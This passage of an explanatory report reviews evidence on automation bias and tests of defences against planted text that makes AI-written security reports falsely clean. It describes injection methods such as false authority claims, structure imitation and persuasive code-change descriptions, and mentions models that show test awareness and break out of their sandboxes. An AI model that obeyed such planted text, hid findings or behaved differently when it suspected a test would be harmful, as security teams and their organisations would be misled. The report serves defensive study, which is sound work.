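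None of these reports describes a person approving an AI-written security report that planted text had made falsely clean. To confirm such a case, an investigator would need the original material, the AI-written report as the reviewer saw it and a record of the approval. If the supplier has since replaced the model, the investigator may also be unable to rerun it without the planted text for comparison. For now, evidence about whether people would approve such a report must come mainly from experiments.

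## How people treat AI reports that say all is well

Researchers studied how people rely on automated aids long before language models could write reports. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one such experiment. *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) called it the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

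### Events the aid did not announce

Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. They also pressed a button when something on the map or gauges needed a response, which happened 100 times over the eight flights. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Skitka told the students in advance that the aid could fail in both ways and that the map and gauges were always right.

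Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). These misses were omission errors. Students made commission errors even more often, following the wrong instructions 65% of the time although the correct information was on their screens.

With the aid, such people's miss rate was about 14 times higher than without it. A firm that had tested them only without the aid would have wrongly expected them to catch nearly everything the aid missed.

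The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility tended to miss more events.

The aid still improved overall accuracy. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those who didn't. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about six fewer right on the other 12. The aid is therefore worth using if its failures are unrelated to what matters most, but much less so if an attacker can influence where it fails, which is the purpose of planted text.

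Skitka's next experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs who shared responsibility for watching the instruments. The second person made no significant difference to the number of missed events. The co-pilots also had to solve arithmetic problems, so the experiment did not test a second reviewer whose only task was to watch, but few organisations have such a reviewer. Explaining the two kinds of error to students beforehand reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors.

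As with a falsely clean report, people in these experiments had evidence of a problem available, but the aid gave no alert and they had to decide whether to look. The tasks differ in other ways. The students had about ten seconds to notice a gauge while steering, whereas the bicycle company's IT manager has all week but has to open a log and search it. The aid also only failed to give an alert, while a green status indicates that nothing is wrong. The 41% is therefore good evidence that an aid can make people less vigilant, but a poor estimate of how often an IT manager would approve a falsely clean report.

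### Rare threats

The students in Skitka's study had to respond to something about once every 40 seconds. A security reviewer may go months without seeing a serious problem, and people are worse at finding things that rarely appear.

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested this with a simulated office job that involved handling emails containing personal information. Participants dealt with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy followed a roughly logarithmic curve, so each halving of the attack rate reduced accuracy by about the same amount, and the decline did not level off as attacks became rarer.

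At a rate of 1%, only three of 300 emails are attacks. Each participant could score only zero, one, two or three, so the result depends on averaging over many people. It would be weak evidence of whether a particular employee was careful.

Research on baggage screening suggests how rarity has this effect. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which the target appeared in as few as 2% or as many as 50% of images. When targets were rare, people looked at fewer objects per image and decided sooner that no target was there. They found fewer of the targets but also raised fewer false alarms, so they were partly searching less and partly requiring more evidence before reporting a target.

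According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people in laboratories can miss 40% or more of targets when the targets appear in a tenth of images or fewer. The paper also cites miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and up to 95% for baggage screeners. Those are the highest figures from particular studies, so they do not describe typical performance on the job.

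Sawyer and Hancock conclude that a better automatic filter makes the remaining attacks rarer, so the person checking what gets through becomes worse at catching them. They call this the prevalence paradox, and they consider the possibility that someone could cause it in an opponent on purpose.

Planted text could have a similar effect without the attacker intending it. If it removes findings from the reports, the reviewer sees fewer problems and has less reason to expect any. In the invented example of 1,000 reports, at most 1.4% of the clean reports were false, which is close to the lowest rate that Sawyer and Hancock tested.

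The email task is closer in subject to a security report than the flight simulator is, but its participants saw the attacks themselves, unlike someone who reads only a falsely clean summary. For that reader, the rarity of attacks probably matters most when he decides whether to open the log.

Many experiments avoid the problem by making threats common. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, a study of how people recognise phishing emails, used equal numbers of phishing and genuine messages. According to the paper, realistic proportions would require participants to judge far more emails. If 1% of emails were phishing, a participant would have to read 2,000 to see 20 phishing attempts. The participants also knew what the study was about and had no time limit. People are likely to do better under these conditions than they would at work.

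### Wrong advice from a language model

Unlike either of these lines of research, two more recent sets of experiments involved advice in fluent prose. In both, researchers deliberately made some of a language model's answers wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

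Doctors who received only error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other group. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

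If the 76.1% covers all six cases, it probably understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because three of those cases came with correct advice. If the doctors did as well as the other group on those three, they chose the right diagnosis about 62% of the time on the three with errors, which is 29 points below the other group's score.

The trial shows that wrong advice could influence trained professionals who were free to ignore it. It had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice. The doctors' position was fairly close to that of someone who approves security reports. However, each doctor had the whole case on the page and had to write an answer, while a reviewer of a clean report may have only the summary and only has to agree with it.

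The error rate was also unrealistically high. Half of the recommendations were wrong, so a doctor who noticed one mistake had good reason to suspect the rest. Readers get no such warning when a reporting model is nearly always right.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, compared people working with and without AI. They gave participants seven reasoning puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer and a correct answer that takes some thought. In the first study, 121 people worked alone and 238 had an assistant built on GPT-4o next to each puzzle. For each puzzle, the assistant gave either the correct answer or the obvious wrong one, with a short explanation. These participants could consult it as much as they liked and entered their own final answers.

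Participants consulted the AI on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When it was wrong, they adopted its answer 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people accept an AI's answer in place of their own reasoning.

The 79.8% may overstate how much the assistant changed people's minds. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves, and those working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong. Some participants who "followed" the assistant would have given the same answer anyway. Comparing the share of correct answers in each condition is a better measure, because it accounts for the errors people would make without the assistant.

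| | No AI | Assistant gives correct answer | Assistant gives wrong answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First study | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third study, ordinary conditions | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third study, with rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first study, access to an assistant with the wrong answer lowered accuracy by about 14 points. But that figure includes people who never consulted it. If the assistant affected only those who did, their accuracy fell by about 27 points. That is a large effect, though much smaller than the 79.8% might suggest.

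People with the assistant also rated their confidence higher, at 77% compared with 65% for those working alone, although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose. A reviewer's confidence in a report may therefore be a poor guide to whether it is right.

The second study, with 485 people, tested time pressure by giving some of them only 30 seconds per puzzle. The limit made them less accurate overall but no more likely to accept wrong advice, which people followed 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it. Giving reviewers more time may therefore not be enough, although 30 seconds on a puzzle is a very different kind of pressure from months of too many alerts.

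In the third study, with 450 people, some participants earned money for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the ordinary condition, which shows that deference can be reduced. But they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and were less accurate with an assistant that was wrong (45.5%) than with no assistant (64.2%).

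Shaw and Nave introduced the reward and the feedback together, so their study cannot separate the effects of the two. An employer can offer a reward, but nobody can tell a reviewer immediately that a clean report was false. If the improvement came mostly from the feedback, it would be hard to reproduce in a SOC without known test cases.

The puzzles had nothing to do with security, and the participants had no professional stake in the result. A puzzle also contains everything needed to find the correct answer, so participants who accepted a wrong one had failed to do some fairly simple reasoning. A reviewer who accepts a falsely clean report may never have seen the relevant evidence. People who often don't check a puzzle answer seem unlikely to be much more diligent about looking for evidence missing from a report, which takes more effort.

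### What analysts say about their own reliance

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who work in SOCs at 17 organisations. They were analysts, engineers, managers and specialists who test defences by attacking them, and all had used language models. They considered report writing one of the tasks that were both valuable and feasible to hand over to the models. One engineer said in the interview that their SOC was testing AI-written text for reports, and later told the researchers that the SOC was using it in production.

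Most interviewees did not want a model to detect or analyse incidents by itself. They expected it to fail mainly because it lacked context. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as suspicious because it had no information showing that they were routine.

When the researchers asked interviewees to rate five risks, almost all gave over-reliance the highest rating. They were mainly worried about missed attacks. Earlier research on security operations centres had found that false alarms were a major complaint, and one security chief summed up the change as "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." A majority wanted models to err towards false alarms rather than missed attacks, and a person to make the final check.

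A few interviewees admitted that they did not always check a model's output. One manager worried that people who find the model works well in everyday life, and then in security work, could skip a review because that is easier, and then skip another. Eventually the model would be making more of the decisions without anyone noticing. This is a plausible account of how a sensible response to a reliable tool becomes automation bias, but the manager was not reporting something that had happened.

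Other interviewees blamed inexperience, tiredness and time pressure. They also said that a model can explain a wrong conclusion convincingly, and that people feel less responsible for a decision they share with it.

Interviews can show what practitioners worry about, but not how often they approve bad reports. Thurner and colleagues point out that people may also exaggerate how carefully they check. The list of risks that the researchers brought to the interviews included over-reliance, which may have made it seem more important. They had left prompt injection off the list because it is an attack method, not a consequence, but many interviewees raised it themselves.

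Many of the interviewees wanted the model to give its reasons and sources so that they could check them. Others doubted that this would help, because citations can be unreliable and the reasoning can sound convincing even when the answer is wrong. Earlier research supports both views. Liu and Gao cite experiments in which explanations made people rely on AI too much, and others in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the answer was easier than doing the task alone. Checking a reported break-in is easier than searching for one alone, but checking a clean report usually isn't, because it means doing much the same search.

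### Analysts who keep the decision

There is better evidence that at least some analysts use language models cautiously. Thurner and colleagues describe a study by Singh and others that recorded 3,090 queries from 45 analysts in one SOC over ten months. The analysts mostly asked for help making sense of something or building context, and 31% of the queries were about understanding commands. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) similarly reports that the analysts in the study used GPT-4 mainly to interpret commands, scripts and system data, and did not treat it as a decision-making authority.

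This is real contrary evidence because it comes from people's behaviour at work over a long period. It suggests that analysts do not simply hand over their judgement when a model becomes available. But they averaged slightly less than seven queries each per month, so they must have done most of their work without the model.

Leaving the decision to the analyst is only a partial protection, however. Suppose an analyst asks what an unfamiliar command does, and the model answers that it belongs to an approved maintenance job because planted text makes that claim. The analyst still decides what to do about the alert, but bases the decision on a false assurance. A log of his queries shows what he asked, but not whether he checked the answer.

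An analyst who asks about a single command is still in a stronger position than someone who reads a weekly summary, because he has already seen the command and knows that it needs explaining. The university analysts described by Banstola and colleagues had a similar advantage, because they chose which tickets to bring to the agent. When a reader receives a clean report without having asked a question, the model has selected what he sees, and neither study supports much optimism about that case.

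### A survey of falling reliance

A survey by Cobalt, which sells penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a customer's systems), also suggests that security staff have become more cautious. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%, New Study Finds* reports that Cobalt surveyed around 450 security professionals in 2025 and 2026. The share of organisations relying entirely on AI automation for testing fell from 29% to 9%. Nearly half of respondents now preferred a mixture of people and automation, and 78% said fully automated tools had missed critical vulnerabilities.

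The 9% is the share of organisations that use automation alone, but the headline presents it as a measure of trust. A company can trust its scanner a lot and still pay for an occasional test by people. Using a mixed approach is also weak evidence that people read the scanner's results carefully, since a manager who signs every clean report would count as human involvement.

Cobalt sells the human expertise that the survey recommends, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The 20-point fall is probably too large to be chance, although a change in who answered the survey could explain some of it. The reports of missed vulnerabilities are also plausible, since the experiments on code review found many ordinary misses.

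Those reports describe only the misses that somebody discovered, so staff may become more sceptical only of tools whose mistakes come to light. The survey is also about scanning for weaknesses, and people may be less sceptical of a model that summarises logs.

### Repeated requests for approval

Many coding agents also ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file, and a busy user may receive dozens of these prompts a day. AI Now argues that this leads to "prompt fatigue", in which people stop considering what they are approving.

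A high approval rate alone would not prove that people approve requests without reading them. Suppose that 95 out of 100 requests are harmless. A careful user approves only those 95, while a user who never reads the prompts approves all 100, including the five harmful ones. The two rates are similar, so to tell these users apart, a researcher has to know which requests were harmful and count how many of those each user approved. The same applies to approvals of security reports.

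A permission prompt is also easier to judge than a clean report in one respect, because it names a specific action. But a weekly report arrives far less often, so fatigue from interruptions should be less of a problem.

Besides warning about fatigue, AI Now advises against using agents, even with tighter restrictions, when developers are under time pressure, because it thinks they could not intervene meaningfully. It also advises against using an agent that reads untrusted data if its output informs security decisions, which seems to rule out the bicycle company's Monday summary.

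The experiments support part of this argument, because trained doctors and ordinary participants both let wrong advice through often enough that human approval should not be an organisation's only protection. But AI Now gives no figures for how often people approve harmful requests or falsely clean reports, and its claim that people could not intervene meaningfully is stronger than the evidence. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected between a fifth and two fifths of the wrong answers they received, and the university analysts rejected a third of their agent's verdicts. How many mistakes reviewers catch probably depends on whether the report gives them anything to question.

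### Expertise and accountability

The evidence is mixed on whether skilled people do better than students. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which an automated system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire to check, but virtually all the pilots shut down an engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer not to shut down the engine.

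These were commission errors, and hesitating during an engine fire can be dangerous. A pilot who has been told of a fire has a better excuse for acting quickly than someone signing a report. But the gap between what the pilots believed they should do and what they did is still relevant. If an organisation only asks its reviewers about their procedures, they could sincerely describe a careful check that they do not perform.

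Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots in their simulator study tended to "remember" seeing signs that they expected but that had not been present. A reviewer who later says he looked at the log and found nothing unusual may be making the same kind of honest mistake. A record of which files he opened would be better evidence than his recollection.

In the same study, researchers made some pilots accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments and less likely to make errors. Requiring a signature on a report also imposes accountability from outside, so it may not produce the feeling of responsibility that went with better checking.

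Feeling accountable may not have caused the better checking either. Mosier and colleagues found the link in an analysis after the experiment, and careful pilots may be more inclined to describe themselves as accountable. To test whether the feeling helps, an employer would first need a way to create it.

In Shaw and Nave's first study, participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong advice. The odds of following it were about three and a half times as high for each standard deviation increase in trust, and about a quarter as high for each standard deviation increase in score on a short reasoning test. People who enjoyed thinking hard were also more accurate when the assistant was wrong.

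The second study found the same relationship with trust, but reasoning ability no longer predicted whether people followed the assistant. However, that analysis combined correct and incorrect advice, and people who reason well have good grounds to follow correct advice, so it did not directly test resistance to wrong answers.

These results do not show that experience in security protects a reviewer. Some of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed believed that junior analysts trust models more, and some thought that only experts could reliably spot a model's mistakes. Both beliefs are plausible, but nobody in those interviews had tested them. If they are right, they create a problem for employers, who often see language models as most useful to junior staff. Expertise also helps less when a report omits an intrusion, because the expert has little to examine.

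### Planted text and human readers

None of these studies tested how people respond to a summary that planted text had corrupted. The experiments on models changed the content of reports, but nobody had to decide whether to approve them. In the experiments on people, the researchers supplied the wrong advice themselves or made the aid miss an event.

Multiplying Pandey and Bhujang's 68% suppression rate by the 41% of events that Skitka's students missed would not give a meaningful overall failure rate, because the students could see the gauges throughout, while a reviewer may see only the model's summary.

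Planted text may also leave traces in the report that a cautious reader would find odd, such as the unfamiliar contact address in the Emerging Evaluations Project's test. The doctors in Pakistan instead saw errors that researchers had written for the study. Errors caused by planted text could be easier to catch than those, or harder if the report simply leaves out the attack.

Thurner and colleagues suggest an experiment that would measure part of this risk. It would compare junior and senior analysts as they sorted alerts under time pressure, with and without a language model, and would vary whether the model gave reasons, sources or a level of confidence. To measure the whole risk, researchers would also have to plant text in some of the logs and let the model write the reports. They would need to include many correctly clean reports, and give some reviewers the original log and others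 only the summary.

Methods for much of this already exist. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) compares people working alone with people assisted by a language model on phishing and intrusion detection. The main obstacle would be keeping serious problems realistically rare. If 2% of reports concerned a serious problem, each reviewer would have to read 1,000 reports to see 20 such cases, which would take about 33 hours at two minutes per report. Making serious problems more common would shorten the work but could also make the reviewers more vigilant.

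## Tests of software defences

Reviewers will miss some falsely clean reports, so it matters how many software can prevent. Researchers have tested several defences, but these are hard to rank because the tests counted different failures.

### Labels, filters and fixed answers

Pandey and Bhujang repeated their log experiment with three simple defences. In the first, they used software to label each log field and told the model in the prompt that the contents were untrusted data. The second added a keyword filter that blanked out suspicious phrases before the text reached the model. The third kept the labels, dropped the filter and restricted the model's output to fixed choices. For a summary, the model could only pick from ready-made templates, some leaning towards "benign" and others towards "malicious".

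The table shows how often planted text succeeded, averaged over classification, summaries and recommendations. The middle column, calculated from the published results, covers only false claims of authority and imitations of the pipeline's structure.

| Defence | All four kinds of planted text | The two more plausible kinds | Worst single result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain prompt | 26.6% | 50.5% | 96% |
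| Labelled fields | 17.3% | 33.2% | 75% |
| Labels and keyword filter | 13.2% | 22.5% | 35% |
| Labels and fixed choices | 11.8% | 23.5% | 38% |

The overall averages make every setup look safer than it is, because they include blunt and disguised orders, which seldom worked even without a defence. Fixed choices did no better than the filter against the more plausible kinds of planted text. Their overall average is lower only because they did better against blunt orders.

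With fixed choices, text imitating the pipeline's structure still corrupted 38% of summaries in the worst case, or about 46 of 120. The restriction takes effect only after the model has read the log. Suppose the bicycle company's model has two templates, one reporting routine traffic and one reporting a likely attack. If planted text leads the model to treat the matter as closed, it will pick the routine template. Fixed choices do keep the attacker's words out of the report, so they would have blocked the contact address in the Emerging Evaluations Project's test.

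Fixed choices did worse than labelled fields alone against false claims of authority on two of the three tasks. The share of malicious logs that the model labelled benign rose from 15% with labelled fields to 33% with fixed choices, and the share for which it recommended no action rose from 11% to 20%. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the first increase occurred because false claims tip more verdicts towards "benign" when the model has only two choices. However, their method description lists three possible labels, so this explanation is uncertain.

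The tests didn't combine the filter with fixed choices, so the benefit of using both is unknown. The published success rates cover only malicious logs, so it is also unclear how many false alarms the defences cause. A defence that made the model call more traffic malicious, harmless or not, would have scored well.

Similar defences all failed in a test on agents. In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) had open models act as assistants in a simulated bank and tried six defences, including prompt warnings, marking of outside text, keyword filters and a second model acting as judge. Without a defence, Qwen3-14B carried out the attacker's action in 81.9% of 576 trials. With a defence, the rate rose to between 83.0% and 88.7%. For two other models, the rate was above 97% without a defence, and no defence brought it below 98%.

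These were unwanted actions such as money transfers, so the rates are weak evidence about false summaries. They are still a reason not to assume that labels that helped gpt-4o-mini will help another model.

Zhu and colleagues had more success with a classifier that reads the model's internal activity as outside text arrives. For Qwen3-8B, it caught 97.4% of hijacked runs at a false-alarm rate of 5%. In the earlier example of 1,000 reports, 20 of them with planted text, those rates would produce about 49 false alarms and 19 correct ones. However, the researchers trained and tested the classifier on the same bank tasks and kinds of attack, and it needs access to the model's internals, which commercial providers rarely give. It might not detect a false assurance, since a model misled by a false claim is still doing the task its operator set.

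### Checking each claim in a separate step

Liu and Gao tested a defence aimed directly at false assurances. Their models had usually accepted an analyser's claim that a safeguard existed without looking for it, so the researchers moved the looking into a step of its own:

1. Software sends the model the function and a numbered list of the analyser's claims. It does not ask whether the function is vulnerable.
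2. For each claim, the model quotes the code that settles the matter and marks the claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear.
3. Software sorts the claims. Confirmed ones stay in the notes, unclear ones get a warning, and refuted ones go into a separate list of claims that the code contradicts.
4. A second call gives the model the function and the sorted notes, and asks for a verdict.

In the GPAC example, the false note cites a line that supposedly checks for negative numbers. The first call finds no such check on that line and refutes the claim. The second call then starts with the information that the tool was wrong.

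Liu and Gao fixed their hypothesis and analysis, then ran the test once on 300 pairs of functions they had not used before. They could insert false assurances in 141 of the vulnerable functions. deepseek-chat found 54% of the flaws in these functions with the ordinary notes and 66% with the separate check, a gain of 12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5 to 19). With the check, it found 23 flaws it had missed with the ordinary notes, and missed six it had found. If the check made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 500 tests (p = 0.002). The check did not change accuracy when the notes were true.

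The gain was about twice the loss that the false assurances had caused. On the same functions, deepseek-chat found about 60% of the flaws with true notes alone and slightly more with false notes and a check. This may be because each false assurance in the test denied the very flaw that the function contained, so refuting it directed the model to that flaw. An attacker's false claim about something else would not help in this way.

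The second model, qwen-plus, detected 84% of the flaws with the check, up from 78% without it. It found 15 flaws it had previously missed and missed seven it had previously found. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight (p = 0.13), so the improvement is not statistically significant. qwen-plus had fewer misses to recover, and the check changed its behaviour less. With the check, the number of answers disputing a note rose from 56 to 114 out of 141 for deepseek-chat, but fell from 61 to 54 for qwen-plus. When the notes were true, qwen-plus's detection rate fell by 5 points with the check, though that could also be chance. The check may still help qwen-plus, since the confidence interval runs from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 13, but a team using that model would have to test it.

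Liu and Gao also tried rewording the notes so that each assurance appeared as a claim to verify, which needs no extra model call and at first seemed to work even better. On the 83 functions used to compare four such strategies, it raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 64% to 82%, a clearly statistically significant increase. On 66 new functions, the rate rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance (p = 0.30).

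The first figure was probably inflated because the researchers used the same functions to pick the best of four strategies and to measure it. The winner of such a comparison often scores well partly by chance. The false assurances also did less damage in the second set, so there was less to recover. Security teams risk the same error whenever they try several prompts on a few dozen test cases and keep the best one.

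Two other results suggest that a separate step works better because it gives the model an explicit statement that a claim is false. Printing the relevant line of code next to each note did not help, even when the line contradicted the note. In a smaller comparison on another set of functions, removing refuted claims without comment gained 6 points, while listing them as contradicted gained 13.

The checking step also makes mistakes. When Liu and Gao tested it separately, deepseek-chat wrongly confirmed 10% of the false assurances, which would then reach the second call looking more trustworthy. It also refuted 45% of the analyser's true warnings. A cautious developer might therefore check only the claims that something is safe and pass every warning through, but they did not test that version.

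The method also needs a source to check claims against, and a log seldom provides one. To verify a claim that traffic was approved, the bicycle company would need a separate list of approved tests that outsiders cannot edit. Software could check the traffic against that list without a language model.

### Removing the contributor's text

A pipeline can also withhold an outsider's claims from the model. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested this by having two review tools, Claude Code and CodeRabbit, examine 33 proposed code changes that reintroduced known vulnerabilities. A persistent attacker got 32 of the 33 changes approved by adjusting the text that accompanied them. The researchers then removed parts of that text and ran the reviews again.

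| Text removed before the review | Changes the tools failed to reject |
|---|---:|
| None | 32 of 33 |
| Description | 16 of 33 |
| Description and commit message | 5 of 33 |
| Description and code comments | 5 of 33 |
| All three | 4 of 33 |

A commit message is the note attached to a saved step. Removing only the description restored detection in half of the 32 cases, 12 of 17 with Claude Code but only 4 of 15 with CodeRabbit. A team that removes only descriptions may therefore be much less protected than it thinks.

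The last four changes had also passed without persuasive text, so bias can't explain why they passed. Three passed because of a bug in CodeRabbit, which rejected them when the researchers simulated a fix for that bug. The fourth brought back a flaw that affects only a configuration the project advises against.

Removing all three kinds of text therefore undid the whole measured effect of the attacks. But the attacker had prepared the attacks for a reviewer that reads everything. An attacker who expected the removal would have to rely on the code itself, and the experiment did not test that.

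In honest changes, the removed text explains what the contributor meant to do, which may not be obvious from the code. Without it, a reviewer may question a deliberate change or miss that a change fails to do its job. Liu and Gao measured a similar loss when they deleted all of the analyser's assurances. The share of flaws that deepseek-chat found fell by 10 percentage points in functions whose notes had been true.

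A description can also expose an attacker when it contradicts the code, and the tools rejected changes for this reason in several reviews. Claude Code approved the change with the obscure configuration flaw when the description was neutral, but rejected it when the description claimed a security improvement and the code did the opposite.

A pipeline could keep some of this benefit by first reviewing the code alone and saving the findings. It would then run a second review that uses the description and can add findings but not remove any. None of these studies tested that arrangement, and it would probably produce more false alarms.

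Log analysis can't copy the remedy directly, because the text an intruder sends may be the only evidence of the break-in.

### Injection results for newer models

Newer models might reduce the problem without any change to the pipeline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model performed similarly to or better than its predecessor, Opus 5, on every prompt-injection test in the document. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attackers succeeded against Opus 5 only 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* states that the benchmark behind these figures came from the security firm Gray Swan, and that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios.

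On the same benchmark, attackers succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time. That model came before GPT-6 Astra, so the figure may not apply to Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 had few failures when the attack came through the chat window and more when it came through tools and external content, as planted text in a log does.

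The choice of test can change how secure a model looks. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on connectors (links to outside services) against attacks the company already knew, and gave it a robustness score of 0.963, which suggests a failure rate of about 4%. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded against the same model 20.8% of the time. The tests differ in more than the number of attempts, but a buyer who saw only the first figure would think the model much more secure than a buyer who saw both.

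As described, these tests measure whether an attacker can get past the model's instructions, mostly when the model acts as an agent. None of the results is a suppression rate. A model could resist every attempt to redirect it and still repeat a false assurance, as Gemini 4 sometimes did in Canale's experiment. The low figures are good evidence about hijacking, but a security team still has to measure for itself how often reports are falsely clean.

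Anthropic has since released two newer models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both models' output expressed suspicion of being in a test more often than that of other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Low attack rates in laboratory tests may therefore somewhat understate the risk.

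Fable's safety filter blocks requests for high-risk security work, such as writing exploits, and Anthropic returns an answer from the older Opus 4.8 instead. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8, compared with 2.0% against Opus 5. A security report might quote enough attack code to trigger the filter, so the pipeline should record which model wrote each answer.

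### Separating instructions from data

Other defences limit what planted text can do, on the assumption that some will always get through. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) argues that general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so developers should restrict agents to narrower tasks. Its main rule is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

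CaMeL, a 2025 design, does this by dividing the work between two models. One sees the user's request but none of the untrusted text, and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads the untrusted text but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each value came from, so it can refuse, for example, to send a private file to an address that came from an untrusted document. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a related system, Microsoft's FIDES, which uses information-flow control to label data and restrict where it can go.

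At the bicycle company, the first model in such a design would plan to fetch the week's log, have the second model summarise it and put the summary in the report. The intruder's text could not add a step that emails the customer database to someone. But the plan already sends the second model's words to the report, as the IT manager requested, so a false summary can get there without breaking any rule. The design protects actions and the movement of data, but it does not ensure that the summary is true.

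Tracking sources would help only a little with web logs. Nearly every line contains something an outsider wrote, so the whole summary would carry the label "untrusted".

The rule from the design patterns becomes more useful if the company treats the green status as an action. A green status ends the week's investigation, which is serious if an intruder caused it. Nothing written by an outsider should then be able to turn the status green. Because the reporting model reads outsiders' text, it should not set the status at all.

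### A safer report builder

Suppose the company rebuilds its Monday report on this principle. It installs three conventional tools. One compares web requests with known attack patterns, another detects unusually large reads from the customer database, and the third detects changed files on the server. Each tool writes its findings to a record that the reporting model can read but not edit. Each finding has a number, a severity and a pointer to the evidence.

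The software also keeps a coverage record, an automatically generated list of what it examined, what it skipped and what failed. This record is useful only with an independent count of what there was to examine. If the web server wrote 412,000 lines that week and a tool stopped after 300,000, the tool's own count would suggest that it had read everything it received, but the server's count would show that 112,000 lines were missing.

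The reporting model then explains the findings in plain language and suggests what to do. Before the report goes out, a program compares it with the record and inserts any finding that the model left out. The program also prints each finding's severity and evidence directly from the record, with the model's explanation underneath as a comment, because the model could pass a check for the finding's number while calling the finding harmless.

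The status comes from a rule:

**"No findings" = no findings in the record, and every expected source read to the end, and no refusals or errors**

If the record contains a serious finding, the status is red. If it contains none but something went unread, the status is "incomplete". A refusal, an empty answer or a truncated read always counts as a failure, even if the rest of the report looks normal.

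The next table shows what would happen in the week of the theft. In the first three rows, the database monitor has recorded a large, unexplained read.

| Event | Original report | Report builder |
|---|---|---|
| The model obeys planted text and omits the theft | Green | Red, with the finding restored |
| The model repeats a false claim that the read was approved | Green | Red, with the claim shown as the model's comment |
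| The model refuses to process the log | Green, with an empty list | Red, with the model's part marked as failed |
| The database log breaks off before the theft | Green | Incomplete |
| The tools read everything but none recognises the theft | Green | "No findings", which is falsely clean |

Pandey and Bhujang recommend several parts of this approach. They want the interface to show where each field came from, and they would let a model recommend inaction only on explicit evidence that a machine can check. They also think the model's output on serious detections should count as advice. Their experiments did not test these measures, so the table is based on the builder's rules, not on measurements.

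A builder that never drops a finding also keeps every false alarm. Organisations often use a model because their tools raise too many alarms, and Canale's models did remove most of the false ones. The model could still group related findings and put the most urgent first, which would save the reader some time without hiding anything.

Too many "incomplete" reports would cause a similar problem. If one faulty log makes every Monday's report incomplete, the IT manager will learn to sign it anyway. The company has to repair the log or formally remove it from the expected list. If it removes the log, the report should state that nobody is checking that log.

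### When the scanner is a language model

The builder protects a finding only after a scanner has recorded it:

**P(problem appears in the report) = P(a scanner records it) × P(the report keeps it, once recorded)**

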